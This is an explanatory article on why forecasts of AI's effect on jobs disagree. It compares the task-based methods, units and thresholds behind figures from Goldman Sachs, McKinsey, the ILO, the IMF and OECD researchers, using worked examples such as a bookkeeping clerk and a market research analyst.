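# Why forecasts of AI's effect on jobs disagree: the methods of consultancies, banks and international organisations, and their use in policy

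## What a forecast of AI's effect on jobs measures

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs estimate how much human work artificial intelligence could do, change or eliminate. Economists made similar estimates for computers and robots in the 2010s. Such forecasts multiplied after 2022, when generative AI, software that produces text, images and code on request, reached the general public. Banks, consultancies and international organisations now issue them regularly, and their results differ widely. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that 3.3% of the world's workers are in the jobs most exposed to AI. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that existing technology could do the work done in 57% of American working hours.

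Part of that gap reflects real disagreement about AI. A larger part, probably, comes from what each forecaster chose to count.

### The headline numbers

The investment bank Goldman Sachs issued one of the first widely quoted estimates in 2023, which it summarises in *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*. In January 2024, Georgieva (2024), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave its staff's estimate in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let’s Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*. The ILO refined its own index in May 2025. *AI threatens one in four jobs* (UN News, 2025) and *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) report the results. The McKinsey figure comes from the firm's research institute, whose *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) compares what machines can do with what each kind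 of work requires.

Two other kinds of figure concern jobs more directly. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys large employers about their plans, most recently for *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026). Goldman Sachs now also forecasts how many workers will have to change jobs. It first did so in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), then gave a higher figure in a podcast, *How will AI impact the labor market*.

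| Issuer | Date | Headline number | Unit | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 300 million worldwide | Full-time job equivalents | How much of the world's work could generative AI automate? |
| IMF (Georgieva) | January 2024 | Almost 40% of world employment | Jobs | How many jobs could AI affect, for better or worse? |
| ILO (UN News, Párraga Pérez) | May 2025 | 25% with some exposure, 3.3% in the highest category | Workers, grouped by occupation | How many people work in occupations whose tasks generative AI could do? |
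| McKinsey (Yee and colleagues) | November 2025 | 57% in the US | Working hours | How much work could existing technology take over, leaving cost and adoption aside? |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2026 | 25% in the US | Working hours | How much work could AI automate? |
| Goldman Sachs | Mid-2026 | 9% in the US, about 15 million people, over ten years | Workers | How many people will have to leave their present jobs? |
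| World Economic Forum | December 2026 | 89 million more by 2032 | Net jobs | How many jobs do large employers expect to add, after subtracting those they end? |

A full-time job equivalent is an accounting unit. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, the economists add the quarters and count one job, although each person still has three-quarters of their work to do. By March 2026 the bank had dropped the word "equivalent" from its own page and referred to 300 million jobs exposed to automation, which sounds like a count of people.

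The same research can yield larger or smaller percentages depending on the unit, such as occupations or hours of work. Goldman Sachs found that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to AI to some degree, and that AI could replace between a quarter and half of the workload in those occupations. If all occupations are treated as equal in size, that is between a sixth and a third of all work, a range that includes the bank's own US figure of 25% of hours. A journalist could take "two-thirds" or "a quarter" from this analysis without misquoting it. McKinsey's report also gives percentages in different units, and the trade outlet Robotics and Automation News (2025) put two of them, 57% of work hours and 40% of jobs, in one heading.

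A net job figure does not show how many jobs are created and displaced, or how much of the change is due to AI. Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, reported that the World Economic Forum's net gain of 89 million jobs is the difference between 217 million that employers expect to create and 128 million that they expect to displace. These totals cover every cause that the employers named, including demographic change, geopolitics and the energy transition. The Chinese finance portal 中财网, in *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), attributed about 19 million of the created jobs and 18 million of the displaced jobs to AI. AI therefore accounts for roughly a seventh of the expected displacement.

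The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts "job disruption" equal to 22% of jobs by 2030, a figure that adds created and displaced jobs together. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs outlook* (2025), a chapter of the same report, puts new jobs at 14% of present employment and displaced jobs at 8%. Anyone who took the 22% for losses would overstate them almost threefold.

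Even forecasts from the same institution can measure different things. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6–7% of US workers. By late June it expected over 9%, but PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* attributed the new figure to a method that counts the flow of workers out of existing jobs, so the rise is weak evidence that the bank's economists had grown more pessimistic about AI. In October, Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reported the same 9% as a fraction.

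### A job as a bundle of tasks

Nearly all these estimates rest on the idea from labour economics that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that machines take over tasks. A bookkeeping clerk in a small firm, for example, enters invoices, matches payments against bank statements, chases customers who pay late and explains the month's figures to the owner. Software that matches payments perfectly removes one of these tasks and leaves her with the others.

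Researchers can apply this idea on a large scale because the US government maintains O*NET, a database of the tasks, activities and abilities involved in roughly 900 occupations. They rate the entries, add up the ratings for each occupation, and multiply the total by the number of people employed in it.

The clerk's job also illustrates the terms used in these forecasts. Her job has *exposure* to AI if AI could do or speed up some of her tasks, whether or not she keeps the job. *Substitution* happens when the software matches the payments in her place. *Augmentation*, which some authors call complementarity, happens when the software drafts the monthly summary and she stays employed and does more or better work. *Displacement* happens when the firm ends her position because of the software, and *reabsorption* when she then finds other work, as a payroll officer or in an occupation that does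 not exist yet. *Gross* job loss counts her old position as lost, while *net* job loss also subtracts the jobs that appeared elsewhere.

AI can reduce the number of jobs in an occupation without being able to do every task in any of them. Suppose an accounting office employs ten clerks and AI takes over 30% of their hours. The office could keep all ten and take on more clients, or it could keep seven. The occupation survives in both cases. The task view is therefore less reassuring than it is often taken to be, even though few jobs consist entirely of tasks that a machine can do.

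Bookkeepers are among 25 occupations in which employment fell by about 25% on average in the five years after a new technology arrived, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, an account of a Goldman Sachs report of October 2026. Goldman's economists picked those occupations because technology had hit them hardest, so the average is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

The effect on the remaining workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, gave Goldman Sachs two examples. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the work, so wages fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and they earned more. On this reasoning, our clerk's pay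 may fall if AI learns to judge how to book an unusual transaction, while the number of clerks may fall if it only learns to type in invoices. The percentage of exposed tasks would be the same in both cases.

### From capability to reabsorption

Between a capable AI system and an unemployed clerk lie several steps:

1. AI can do the task. A system matches payments to invoices as reliably as the clerk does.
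2. A firm adopts it. Her employer buys the system, connects it to the accounts and uses it routinely.
3. The firm saves hours. She spends less time on matching, even after she has checked the system's output.
4. The firm cuts jobs. It ends her position, or leaves it empty when she retires, instead of giving her other work.
5. The worker finds other work, or fails to.

Each step can fail or take years. Thompson divides the second step into two requirements. The AI must have all the information the task requires, which in a doctor's office means access to private medical records, and it must be cheap enough to be worth running. Past technologies also spread slowly. Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, almost two decades after cloud computing became widely available.

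The fourth step depends on demand. An employer who can produce accounts more cheaply may win more customers and need as many clerks as before. The fifth depends on the rest of the economy. Joseph Briggs, who leads Goldman Sachs' work on the subject, expects new jobs to eventually absorb everyone AI displaces. He forecasts that even if AI displaced 9% of workers over ten years, unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point in any year. A displacement forecast and an unemployment forecast for the same scenario can therefore differ by a factor of ten.

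Different kinds of forecast start and end at different steps in this chain. Ratings of technical capability, such as McKinsey's 57% and Goldman's 25% of hours, cover only the first step, and McKinsey states that its figure is "not a forecast of job losses". The exposure indices of the ILO and the IMF also stop there, although IMF staff discuss the fourth step without estimating it. Georgieva reports that AI may affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that roughly half of these may benefit while employers may need fewer people for the other half.

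Employer surveys skip the early steps and ask firms about the fourth, along with the jobs they plan to create. They do not track the workers who leave. Forecasts based on past technologies, including Goldman's 9%, assume that firms have completed the first three steps. They start from a rise in productivity and use history to estimate how many workers it will displace. Statistics on hiring, layoffs and unemployment record the last two steps as they happen, so they are the firmest evidence but the least useful for forecasting.

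### 47% or 9%

The first public dispute over such numbers came well before ChatGPT and concerned the task view. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at risk from computerisation. They started from O*NET's descriptions of occupations, which they merged into 702 categories. At a workshop, machine learning researchers judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform an occupation's tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne kept the 70 occupations on which these experts were most confident.

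Frey and Osborne extended those verdicts to the other 632 occupations with a statistical model that related each verdict to nine attributes of the occupation, such as manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. They chose these attributes to capture what they called engineering bottlenecks: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity and social intelligence. The model gave every occupation a probability of automation, and they counted everyone who worked in an occupation above 70%, which they called high risk. They gave only a loose timescale, perhaps a decade or two, and stressed that they were judging technical capability alone.

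Researchers soon applied the scores to other countries by matching them to each country's mix of occupations. Their estimates were about 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany.

In an OECD working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which they counted as hard to automate. They found that the same was true of only 4% of retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 92%.

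Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated the risk of automation for individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used an international survey in which people reported the tasks they actually did. From the US answers, they estimated how those tasks, along with education, pay, firm size and other characteristics, related to Frey and Osborne's scores. They then used the resulting formula to give each surveyed worker a probability of automation. With Frey and Osborne's 70% threshold, they found 9% of jobs at high risk in the United States and 9% on average across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The share in Germany was also 12%, compared with 59% under the occupational method.

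Both papers rest on the same expert judgements of what machines could do in 70 occupations, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their formula to Frey and Osborne's scores. Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, which put most jobs near the top or bottom of the scale. When Arntz and colleagues scored each job by its own tasks instead, the scores moved towards the middle and a great many fell below 70%. Some of this shift is surely real, since clerks do different tasks from one another. Some may be an artefact, because a fitted formula pulls its predictions towards the average when the survey answers only partly explain the scores. Arntz and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

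A job that scores below 70% is not necessarily safe either. A clerk who spends her mornings matching payments and her afternoons with clients may fall outside the 9%, but a count of automatable hours would still include her mornings. Arntz and colleagues also warned against reading even their 9% as job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour. These objections concern the later steps of the chain.

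A later OECD paper shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold. It also rated tasks within jobs, across 32 countries, and found that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of automation, according to a summary posted by the Center for Jobs. A further 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%, so a 50% threshold would have raised the task-based share to 46%.

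## Analysts' ratings of what AI can do: Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

The estimates that banks and consultancies have made since ChatGPT's release depend just as much on thresholds, but their analysts set them on a different scale. Frey and Osborne and the OECD researchers asked how likely it was that a machine could take over a job. Analysts at Goldman Sachs and McKinsey instead judge how difficult a task AI can manage, then add up the work that is no harder. Goldman's economists arrived at 25% of American work, and McKinsey's researchers at 57% of American working hours.

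### Goldman's thirteen activities

The 25% comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published at Goldman Sachs in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted to know how much work generative AI could take over if it lived up to its promise, so they were looking some way beyond the systems available at the time.

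O*NET describes every occupation in terms of the same broad work activities, such as getting information, scheduling work or handling objects. Each activity has a rating for its importance in the occupation and another for the level of difficulty at which people in that occupation perform it, on a scale that runs up to 7. Goldman's economists used these ratings in five steps:

1. They picked the activities that generative AI could automate. From earlier studies of its likely uses, they judged that 13 of 39 activities qualified.
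2. They set a limit on difficulty. In their main estimate AI can do the 13 activities up to level 4 and nothing harder.
3. They ruled out automation in occupations whose workers spend a significant share of their time outdoors or on physical labour.
4. For each occupation they estimated the share of the workload that AI could replace, using an average in which important and complex activities weigh more.
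5. They weighted each occupation by the number of people it employs and added up the results.

Most of the 13 activities involve collecting, processing, analysing or recording information. The rest include scheduling, planning, checking compliance with rules, explaining information to others, and administration. The remaining 26, including creative thinking, selling and coaching, count as out of AI's reach however easy the task is.

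O*NET illustrates its levels with sample tasks, some of which appear in Goldman's appendix:

| Activity | Level 1 or 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Follow a standard blueprint | Review a budget | Study international tax laws |
| Checking compliance | Review forms for completeness | Evaluate a complicated insurance claim | Rule on a complicated motion in court |
| Scheduling | Book patients into a fixed timetable | Draw up the rota for a large shop | Schedule a conference with parallel sessions |
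| Interpreting information | Interpret a blood pressure reading | Interpret how foreign tax laws apply to US exports | Interpret a complex physics experiment for the public |

O*NET's compilers wrote this scale to describe people's jobs, and it fits machines badly. Working out how foreign tax laws apply to American exports sits at level 4, so Goldman's economists count it as work for AI. Studying international tax laws sits at level 6 and stays with people, although it is hard to see how a system could do one without the other. Checking whether bread is done sits at level 2 of another activity on the list, monitoring, but a language model cannot look into an oven. (The exclusion of physical occupations presumably takes care of most bakers.)

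The limit is also out of date, because AI systems now routinely do work that O*NET would place at level 6, such as compiling data for a complex scientific report.

### One occupation, step by step

Market research analysts are a useful test case because much of their work consists of activities on Goldman's list. O*NET gives them a level of 5.35 for getting information. *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, by the researcher Matuschak, uses that figure to examine the method. The other ratings in this table are illustrative, and a real calculation would cover more activities.

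| Activity | On Goldman's list? | Importance (1–5) | Level (up to 7) | Weight | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Yes | 5 | 5.35 | 26.75 | No, above level 4 |
| Analysing data | Yes | 5 | 5 | 25 | No, above level 4 |
| Recording information | Yes | 4 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Scheduling work | Yes | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Administration | Yes | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Thinking creatively | No | 4 | 5 | 20 | No, not on the list |
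| Communicating with clients | No | 4 | 4 | 16 | No, not on the list |

Each activity's weight here is its importance multiplied by its level. This formula is a guess, since Hatzius and colleagues mention an average weighted by importance and complexity but do not give the formula. The weights total 121.75, of which the three activities that AI can do make up 34. AI could therefore replace about 28% of the analyst's workload, well below the 50% at which Goldman's economists would treat the job as likely to be replaced.

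The result depends heavily on whether the two largest activities fall within the limit. If the limit were 5.5 instead of 4, getting information and analysing data would both count, and the analyst's share would rise from 28% to 70%. Difficulty also affects the calculation twice, because a demanding activity is more likely to exceed the limit and it carries more weight. This lowers the scores of skilled occupations.

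Matuschak objected to the use of a single level for a whole activity. An analyst who gets information at level 5.35 surely does not do all of it at that level. Looking up population figures is easier than piecing together a competitor's sales from scattered hints, but Goldman's economists leave both tasks to her rather than to AI. Matuschak suspected that they were underestimating AI's effect, because a firm could automate the easy part and manage with a much smaller team. If half of her information work were at level 4 or below, the share of her work that AI could do in the example would rise from 28% to 39%.

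The method can also overstate what AI can do. In the example, recording information has an average level of exactly 4, so all of it counts as work AI can do, including the parts that are harder than average. If half of it were too hard, the analyst's share would fall to 21%.

The second error is probably the larger one for the economy as a whole. When Goldman's economists raised the limit from 4 to 6, their estimate for the United States rose only from 25% to 27%, so counting just the easy parts of activities rated between 4 and 6 could add at most two percentage points. Most of the 25% comes from activities rated at 4 or below, which Goldman counts in full, including their hard parts. Matuschak is right about the analyst, but correcting for his objection would barely change the overall estimate.

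### From a quarter of American work to 300 million jobs

Hatzius and colleagues found the highest shares in the US in office and administrative support (46%), which includes bookkeeping clerks, and in legal work (44%). The shares were 6% in construction, 4% in maintenance and repair, and 1% in building and grounds cleaning.

Some of the results in between are odd. Computer and mathematical occupations came out at 29%, slightly below sales and only a point above farming, fishing and forestry, though programming has since become one of the things AI does best. O*NET's separate activity for working with computers is not among the 13, and much of what programmers do probably rates above level 4.

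The bank calculated its 25% by weighting activities by importance and complexity, neither of which measures how many hours an activity takes. It now presents the figure as a share of working hours, which would be accurate only if important and complex activities also took up proportionately more of the week.

Goldman's economists then extended the estimate to other countries. They matched their occupational scores to the European classification of occupations and got about 24% of work in the euro area. For the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and made what they called a conservative assumption, that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies, where farms work very differently. They arrived at 18% of work worldwide, with lower shares in poorer countries.

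The last step, from 18% to the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, produced the most famous number but is the least documented, because the economists give the result without the calculation. The figure of 300 million is 18% of about 1.7 billion, but well over three billion people work worldwide, and 18% of them would be something like 600 million. Converting part-time work into full-time jobs and leaving out countries that the bank does not follow might each explain part of the difference. The published figure therefore seems low by the bank's own method.

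Hatzius and colleagues were more careful with their 25% estimate than most of those who quoted it. They left the results out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts because they considered AI's capabilities and the timing of its adoption too uncertain. They also described the estimate as conservative and charted it beside five earlier ones, which ranged from 23% to 47%.

That chart mixes different measures under one label, the share of employment exposed to automation. Frey and Osborne's 47% counts whole jobs, whereas Goldman's 25% adds up parts of jobs. McKinsey's 23%, from 2017, is apparently its central forecast of the share of working hours that firms would actually automate by 2030. Its estimate of the share that could technically be automated was already about twice as high.

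### McKinsey's two thousand activities

The researchers at McKinsey work with much smaller pieces. Yee and colleagues divide about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 detailed activities, also from O*NET, and combine them with official statistics on employment. They then rate every activity in three stages:

1. They determine which capabilities a person uses to carry out the activity today. Cognitive capabilities include understanding language, logical reasoning, creativity and navigation. Social and emotional capabilities form another group. Physical capabilities include strength and large movements, fine motor skills and mobility.
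2. They determine how proficient the person has to be in each of these.
3. They compare that level with what existing technology can do. If the technology is good enough, the hours spent on the activity count as automatable.

Suppose that the market research analyst works 40 hours a week. She spends 8 of them collecting published figures, 4 interviewing customers, 10 analysing data, 8 writing up results, and 10 discussing with clients what to study and what the findings mean. McKinsey's researchers would rate each activity separately. If they judged technology proficient enough to collect the figures, analyse the data and write up the results, 26 hours, or 65% of her week, would be automatable.

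These hours, like the ratings in the previous example, are only illustrative, so the gap between 65% and 28% is not evidence about real analysts. But collecting published figures now counts even though interviewing customers does not, which largely answers Matuschak's objection. A milder version of the problem remains, because some published figures are harder to find than others.

McKinsey uses *agents* to mean all machines that do nonphysical work and *robots* to mean all machines that do physical work. These definitions are unusually broad, so an agent can be a conventional accounting program with no AI in it.

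Activities that need no physical capability make up 65% of American working hours. Yee and colleagues estimate that agents could do about two-thirds of this work, or 44% of all hours. The other 35% of hours require physical capabilities, and robots could do a little more than a third of that work, or 13% of all hours. Together, these shares make up the headline figure of 57%.

Much of the work left to people depends on social and emotional skills. About a third of nonphysical work hours use these skills, and McKinsey thinks machines can't do most of that work. Its examples are a teacher reading a student's expression and a salesperson sensing that a client is losing interest. In physical work, the obstacles to automation are dexterity and awareness of the surroundings.

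The figure of 40% of jobs, which the trade press reported beside the 57%, comes from the same ratings. McKinsey sorted occupations by the kind of worker or machine that could do most of the work. Occupations suited mainly to agents, such as accountants, lawyers and software developers, employ 30% of American workers. Those suited mainly to robots, such as cooks and welders, employ 8%, and those suited to a mixture of agents and robots employ another 2%. The 40% is therefore a share of whole jobs, including the hours that no machine can do, and it leaves out the automatable hours in other jobs.

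Fortune (2025) reported the 57% as the share of hours that "current technologies" could automate in theory. McKinsey's definition of "current" includes technology that researchers have demonstrated only in a laboratory, so an activity can count as automatable even if no firm could buy a machine to do it.

According to Yee and colleagues, most humanoid robots can run untethered for only two to four hours on a charge. Advanced models that are safe to work near people cost between $150,000 and $500,000 each, and the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before firms adopted them on a large scale. These limits do not lower the 13% of hours that McKinsey assigns to robots, because that figure leaves out cost.

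In one respect, though, the 57% is a cautious estimate. McKinsey relies on experts to judge what technology can do, and because they disagree, it calculates an early and a late scenario. The 57% comes from the late scenario, which reflects the views of the more sceptical experts. In the early scenario, the American figure is 65%.

### How the estimate has changed since 2017

In 2017, McKinsey put the technical potential for automation at about half of all working time worldwide. In June 2023, *The economic potential of generative AI* raised the figure to between 60% and 70%, mainly because generative AI had become much better at understanding language. The November 2025 headline figure is 57%, but it uses the late scenario and covers only the United States, so the drop probably reflects a change of presentation rather than a lower estimate. In the early scenario, Yee and colleagues still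 give 60% to 70% of the world's working hours. They also raised the estimated value of the worldwide potential from about $26 trillion a year to $28.7 trillion.

In May 2026 McKinsey published a European sequel to Yee and colleagues' report, covering ten countries with more than three-quarters of the region's workforce. McKinsey estimates the technical potential for automation in these countries at 58% of working hours, with agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 14. National figures range from 54% to 64% and tend to be higher in countries with more routine or structured work. The sequel repeats the 57% figure for the United States.

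Both reports give the technical potential as of 2024. The European researchers applied that assessment to a new set of countries without rating the technology again, so the latest McKinsey estimate reflects what the technology could do about two years ago. McKinsey recommended regular updates as the technology improved.

### McKinsey's adoption scenarios

McKinsey also forecasts how much of the technical potential firms will use, which is adoption, the second step of the chain. These forecasts are much lower than its estimates of technical potential. McKinsey models the time firms need to develop and integrate a system, the system's cost compared with the wages it saves, and other influences such as labour law, customers' acceptance and workers' skills.

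In 2023 McKinsey expected firms to have automated half of today's work activities by some date between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint around 2045. The range is wide mostly because McKinsey was unsure how quickly firms would adopt the technology. McKinsey uses "early" and "late" for both its adoption scenarios and its judgements about technical potential, but the two are separate.

Yee and colleagues now give a midpoint estimate that 27% of current US working hours will be automated by 2030. The share ranges from 20% in healthcare to 31% in manufacturing. They value these hours at $2.9 trillion a year in wages, compared with $6.4 trillion if firms immediately automated everything that is technically possible. They leave out the cost of buying and running the machines, and make no assumption about what people do with the time saved.

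To reach the midpoint, firms would have to use almost half of the 2024 technical potential by 2030, much faster than they took up electricity or cloud computing. Nearly 90% of companies say they have invested in AI, but fewer than 40% report measurable gains. The forecast is somewhat more plausible because McKinsey attributes only $1.4 trillion of the $2.9 trillion to recent advances in generative AI. The other $1.5 trillion comes from older kinds of automation, which firms have been installing for years. Even so, 27% by 2030 looks more like an optimistic forecast than a central one.

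Faster adoption would raise McKinsey's estimates a great deal. In its index of how exposed individual skills are to automation by 2030, quality assurance scores 28% at the midpoint and about 50% in the early scenario. McKinsey's European report considers only the midpoint and a slower path. It gives a range of 15% to 25% of hours automated by 2030, and the value falls from $1.9 trillion at the midpoint to $1.1 trillion on the slower path.

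### Why one estimate is 25% and the other 57%

Neither headline figure measures adoption, so the 32-point difference between them must come from what the analysts counted as work that AI could do.

| | Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | McKinsey (Yee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI, as promised in March 2023 | All automation that existed in 2024, including laboratory demonstrations |
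| Units of work | 39 broad activities, 13 of them open to AI | About 2,000 detailed activities, all of them rated |
| Limit on ability | Level 4 of 7 for every activity | The proficiency that each activity requires |
| Physical work | Physical and outdoor occupations excluded | Robots included |
| Weights | Importance and complexity, then employment | Working hours |
| US result | 25% | 57%, or 65% in the early scenario |

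The easiest difference to measure is the treatment of robots. They account for 13 of McKinsey's 57 percentage points, while Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman excluded nearly all the work that robots do. When they dropped this exclusion, assuming that AI would work together with robots and other machinery, their estimate rose from 25% to 35%. Physical work therefore explains about a third to two-fifths of the gap between the two estimates.

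For agents alone, McKinsey's figure is 44% of hours, against Goldman's 25%. Part of this difference also comes from physical occupations. Goldman's economists excluded whole occupations, including tasks such as a roofer's invoicing. McKinsey rates the invoicing separately from the roofing and counts it among the hours that agents could cover.

Another part of the difference comes from older software. Goldman's economists estimated the effect of generative AI alone, whereas McKinsey counts everything a machine can do, including work that ordinary programs could have done before 2022. McKinsey does not split its 57% by type of technology, but if hours divided in the same way as the $2.9 trillion, generative AI would account for roughly 28 of the 57 points, close to Goldman's 25%. The match may be a coincidence, since the $2.9 trillion measures wages and depends on assumptions about adoption.

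Goldman's economists wrote in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, and McKinsey's assessment reflects at least another year of rapid progress. This difference in dates matters less than it seems to, because Goldman was estimating what generative AI would eventually do, while McKinsey rated what machines could already do. Other things being equal, a forecast of future ability should be higher than a rating of present ability, but Goldman's forecast was far lower than McKinsey's rating.

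The list of 13 activities probably limits Goldman's estimate much more than the cap at level 4, which by the bank's own calculation lowers the estimate by only two points. However capable AI becomes, work outside the list can't count, and that includes a good deal of creative work, communication and computing that AI can now help with or take over. This also explains how the bank could still give 25% in March 2026, after three years of enormous improvement in AI. The estimate can hardly rise unless the economists revise the list or include physical work.

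McKinsey's inclusion of laboratory technology has the opposite effect, but nobody outside the firm can say how large it is, because McKinsey publishes no estimate restricted to products on the market. It probably inflates the figure for robots more than the one for agents, because a language model that performs well in a laboratory can reach millions of users within months, while a robot hand that can pick up delicate objects in a demonstration may be years from use in a factory. Some of the software that McKinsey's experts knew only from demonstrations in 2024 is now on sale. For agents, the age of the assessment may therefore already be a bigger source of error than the inclusion of prototypes, and it would make the 44% too low.

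## Exposure indices of the ILO, the IMF and the OECD

International organisations mostly score each occupation for its exposure to AI, set a threshold, and count the people who work in occupations above it, whereas Goldman Sachs and McKinsey add up hours of work. The ILO's 25% and the IMF's 40% both come from exposure indices.

### Halving the time a task takes

Much of the later work on language models borrows from the rating scheme in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in March 2023, the same month as Goldman's estimate. The scheme defines a task as exposed if a language model would let a person finish it in half the time or less without loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

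They sorted tasks into three categories. The examples here come from the bookkeeping clerk's job and are illustrative.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model saves little time or makes the work worse | Collecting a box of paper receipts from a client |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone halves the time | Drafting a reminder to a customer who pays late |
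| E2, exposure with extra software | A chatbot alone does not halve the time, but software built on the model could | Matching payments against bank statements |

The raters had in mind a model of the GPT-3.5 generation that handled only text and code. Anything that needed images went into E2.

The researchers labelled many of the tasks themselves and also hired raters who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. These raters knew language models well but little about most of the occupations, and they often did not see which occupation an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 then rated all 19,265 tasks in O*NET, using instructions the researchers had adjusted to bring its ratings closer to a sample of their own.

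Eloundou and colleagues combined the categories into three measures. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the middle one also counts each E2 task as half, and the highest counts both in full.

| Measure | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 15% | 14% |
| E1 + half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% |

By the middle measure, which gives the two most quoted results, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. On the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3% by the lowest measure and 49% by the highest, which differ only in whether they count software that did not yet exist.

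The human raters and GPT-4 put similar shares of tasks in E1 (15% and 14%), but the published figures imply that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that the human raters put there. They agreed on 81% of tasks when deciding what a chatbot could do alone, but two raters who each picked about 15% of tasks at random would agree on about 75%. On the highest measure, they agreed on 82% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They therefore agreed fairly well on where language models might eventually be useful, but poorly on what ChatGPT could already do.

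Exposure tended to rise with pay, and it was higher in jobs that need writing and programming. Oddly, barbers came out as fairly exposed. The researchers linked this to their weighting of tasks, which gave those that O*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplementary ones but did not use its finer ratings of each task's importance.

These ratings are now out of date, because developers have since built much of the software that was hypothetical in E2, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5. The highest measure is therefore a better guide to the present than the lowest, and may still be too low. Many later studies nevertheless reuse the 2023 scores, so a recent study may rely on old judgements of AI. The ratings also do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

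### How the ILO built its index

ILO researchers scored each task from 0 to 1, where 1 means that generative AI could do it without any human operator. For their first index, in August 2023, they had GPT-4 score the task descriptions in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Some of the scores were too high, such as those of up to 0.9 for taking minutes and scheduling appointments, where people still do much of the work.

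For the revision of May 2025, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, turned to Poland. The Polish labour ministry keeps a list of 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08, and its occupations fit into the international ones. The researchers first had three language models score the whole list, but the models differed too much for them to know which one to trust. They then brought in human judgement:

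1. They drew a sample of 2,861 tasks that represented nine broad occupational groups, such as managers, clerical workers and machine operators.
2. They surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland. Each saw 35 tasks from their own broad group and moved a slider from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). After removing 105 people who mostly answered "don't know", the researchers had 52,558 ratings, or about 18 for each task.
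3. Specialists from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and the ministry reviewed 608 of the tasks and changed the scores they disagreed with.
4. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, compared the workers' and the specialists' scores and proposed a final one, with reasons. The researchers averaged the two proposals. They had the same models adjust the other 2,253 tasks, using similar tasks that the specialists had reviewed as a guide.
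5. The researchers gave GPT-4o these results as examples and had it score all 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08. They checked 364 tasks by hand because the scores had moved a long way since 2023, and settled the 64 hardest cases in discussion.

Workers and specialists often disagreed. Workers gave welding an average score of 0.43, which the specialists cut to 0.05 because a language model cannot handle a welding torch. Workers gave drawing up a household budget 0.37, while the specialists gave it 0.64. The final scores followed the specialists' ratings in both cases.

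### What the workers' ratings can show

The survey of workers is the most distinctive part of the ILO's method and the easiest to misread. The workers mostly rated tasks from other people's jobs. For 91.5% of the tasks, they did not report doing similar work themselves. A professional, for example, might have rated the work of an actor, an accountant or a chemist, because all three belong to the same broad group of occupations.

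Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. The researchers showed everyone a short description of what such systems can do, but this can hardly replace experience. Frequent users of AI gave higher scores, as did people who knew the task. A more experienced sample would therefore probably have given higher scores, though enthusiasm for AI might lead people both to use it more and to give higher scores.

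A worker who sets the slider at 40 may mean that AI could do 40% of the task, that it has a 40% chance of doing all of it, or that it could do the task badly. The average of 18 such answers is therefore a reasonable summary of opinion but a poor measure of AI's capability. The ratings can help most with practical matters, such as how much handling, checking and talking to people a task involves.

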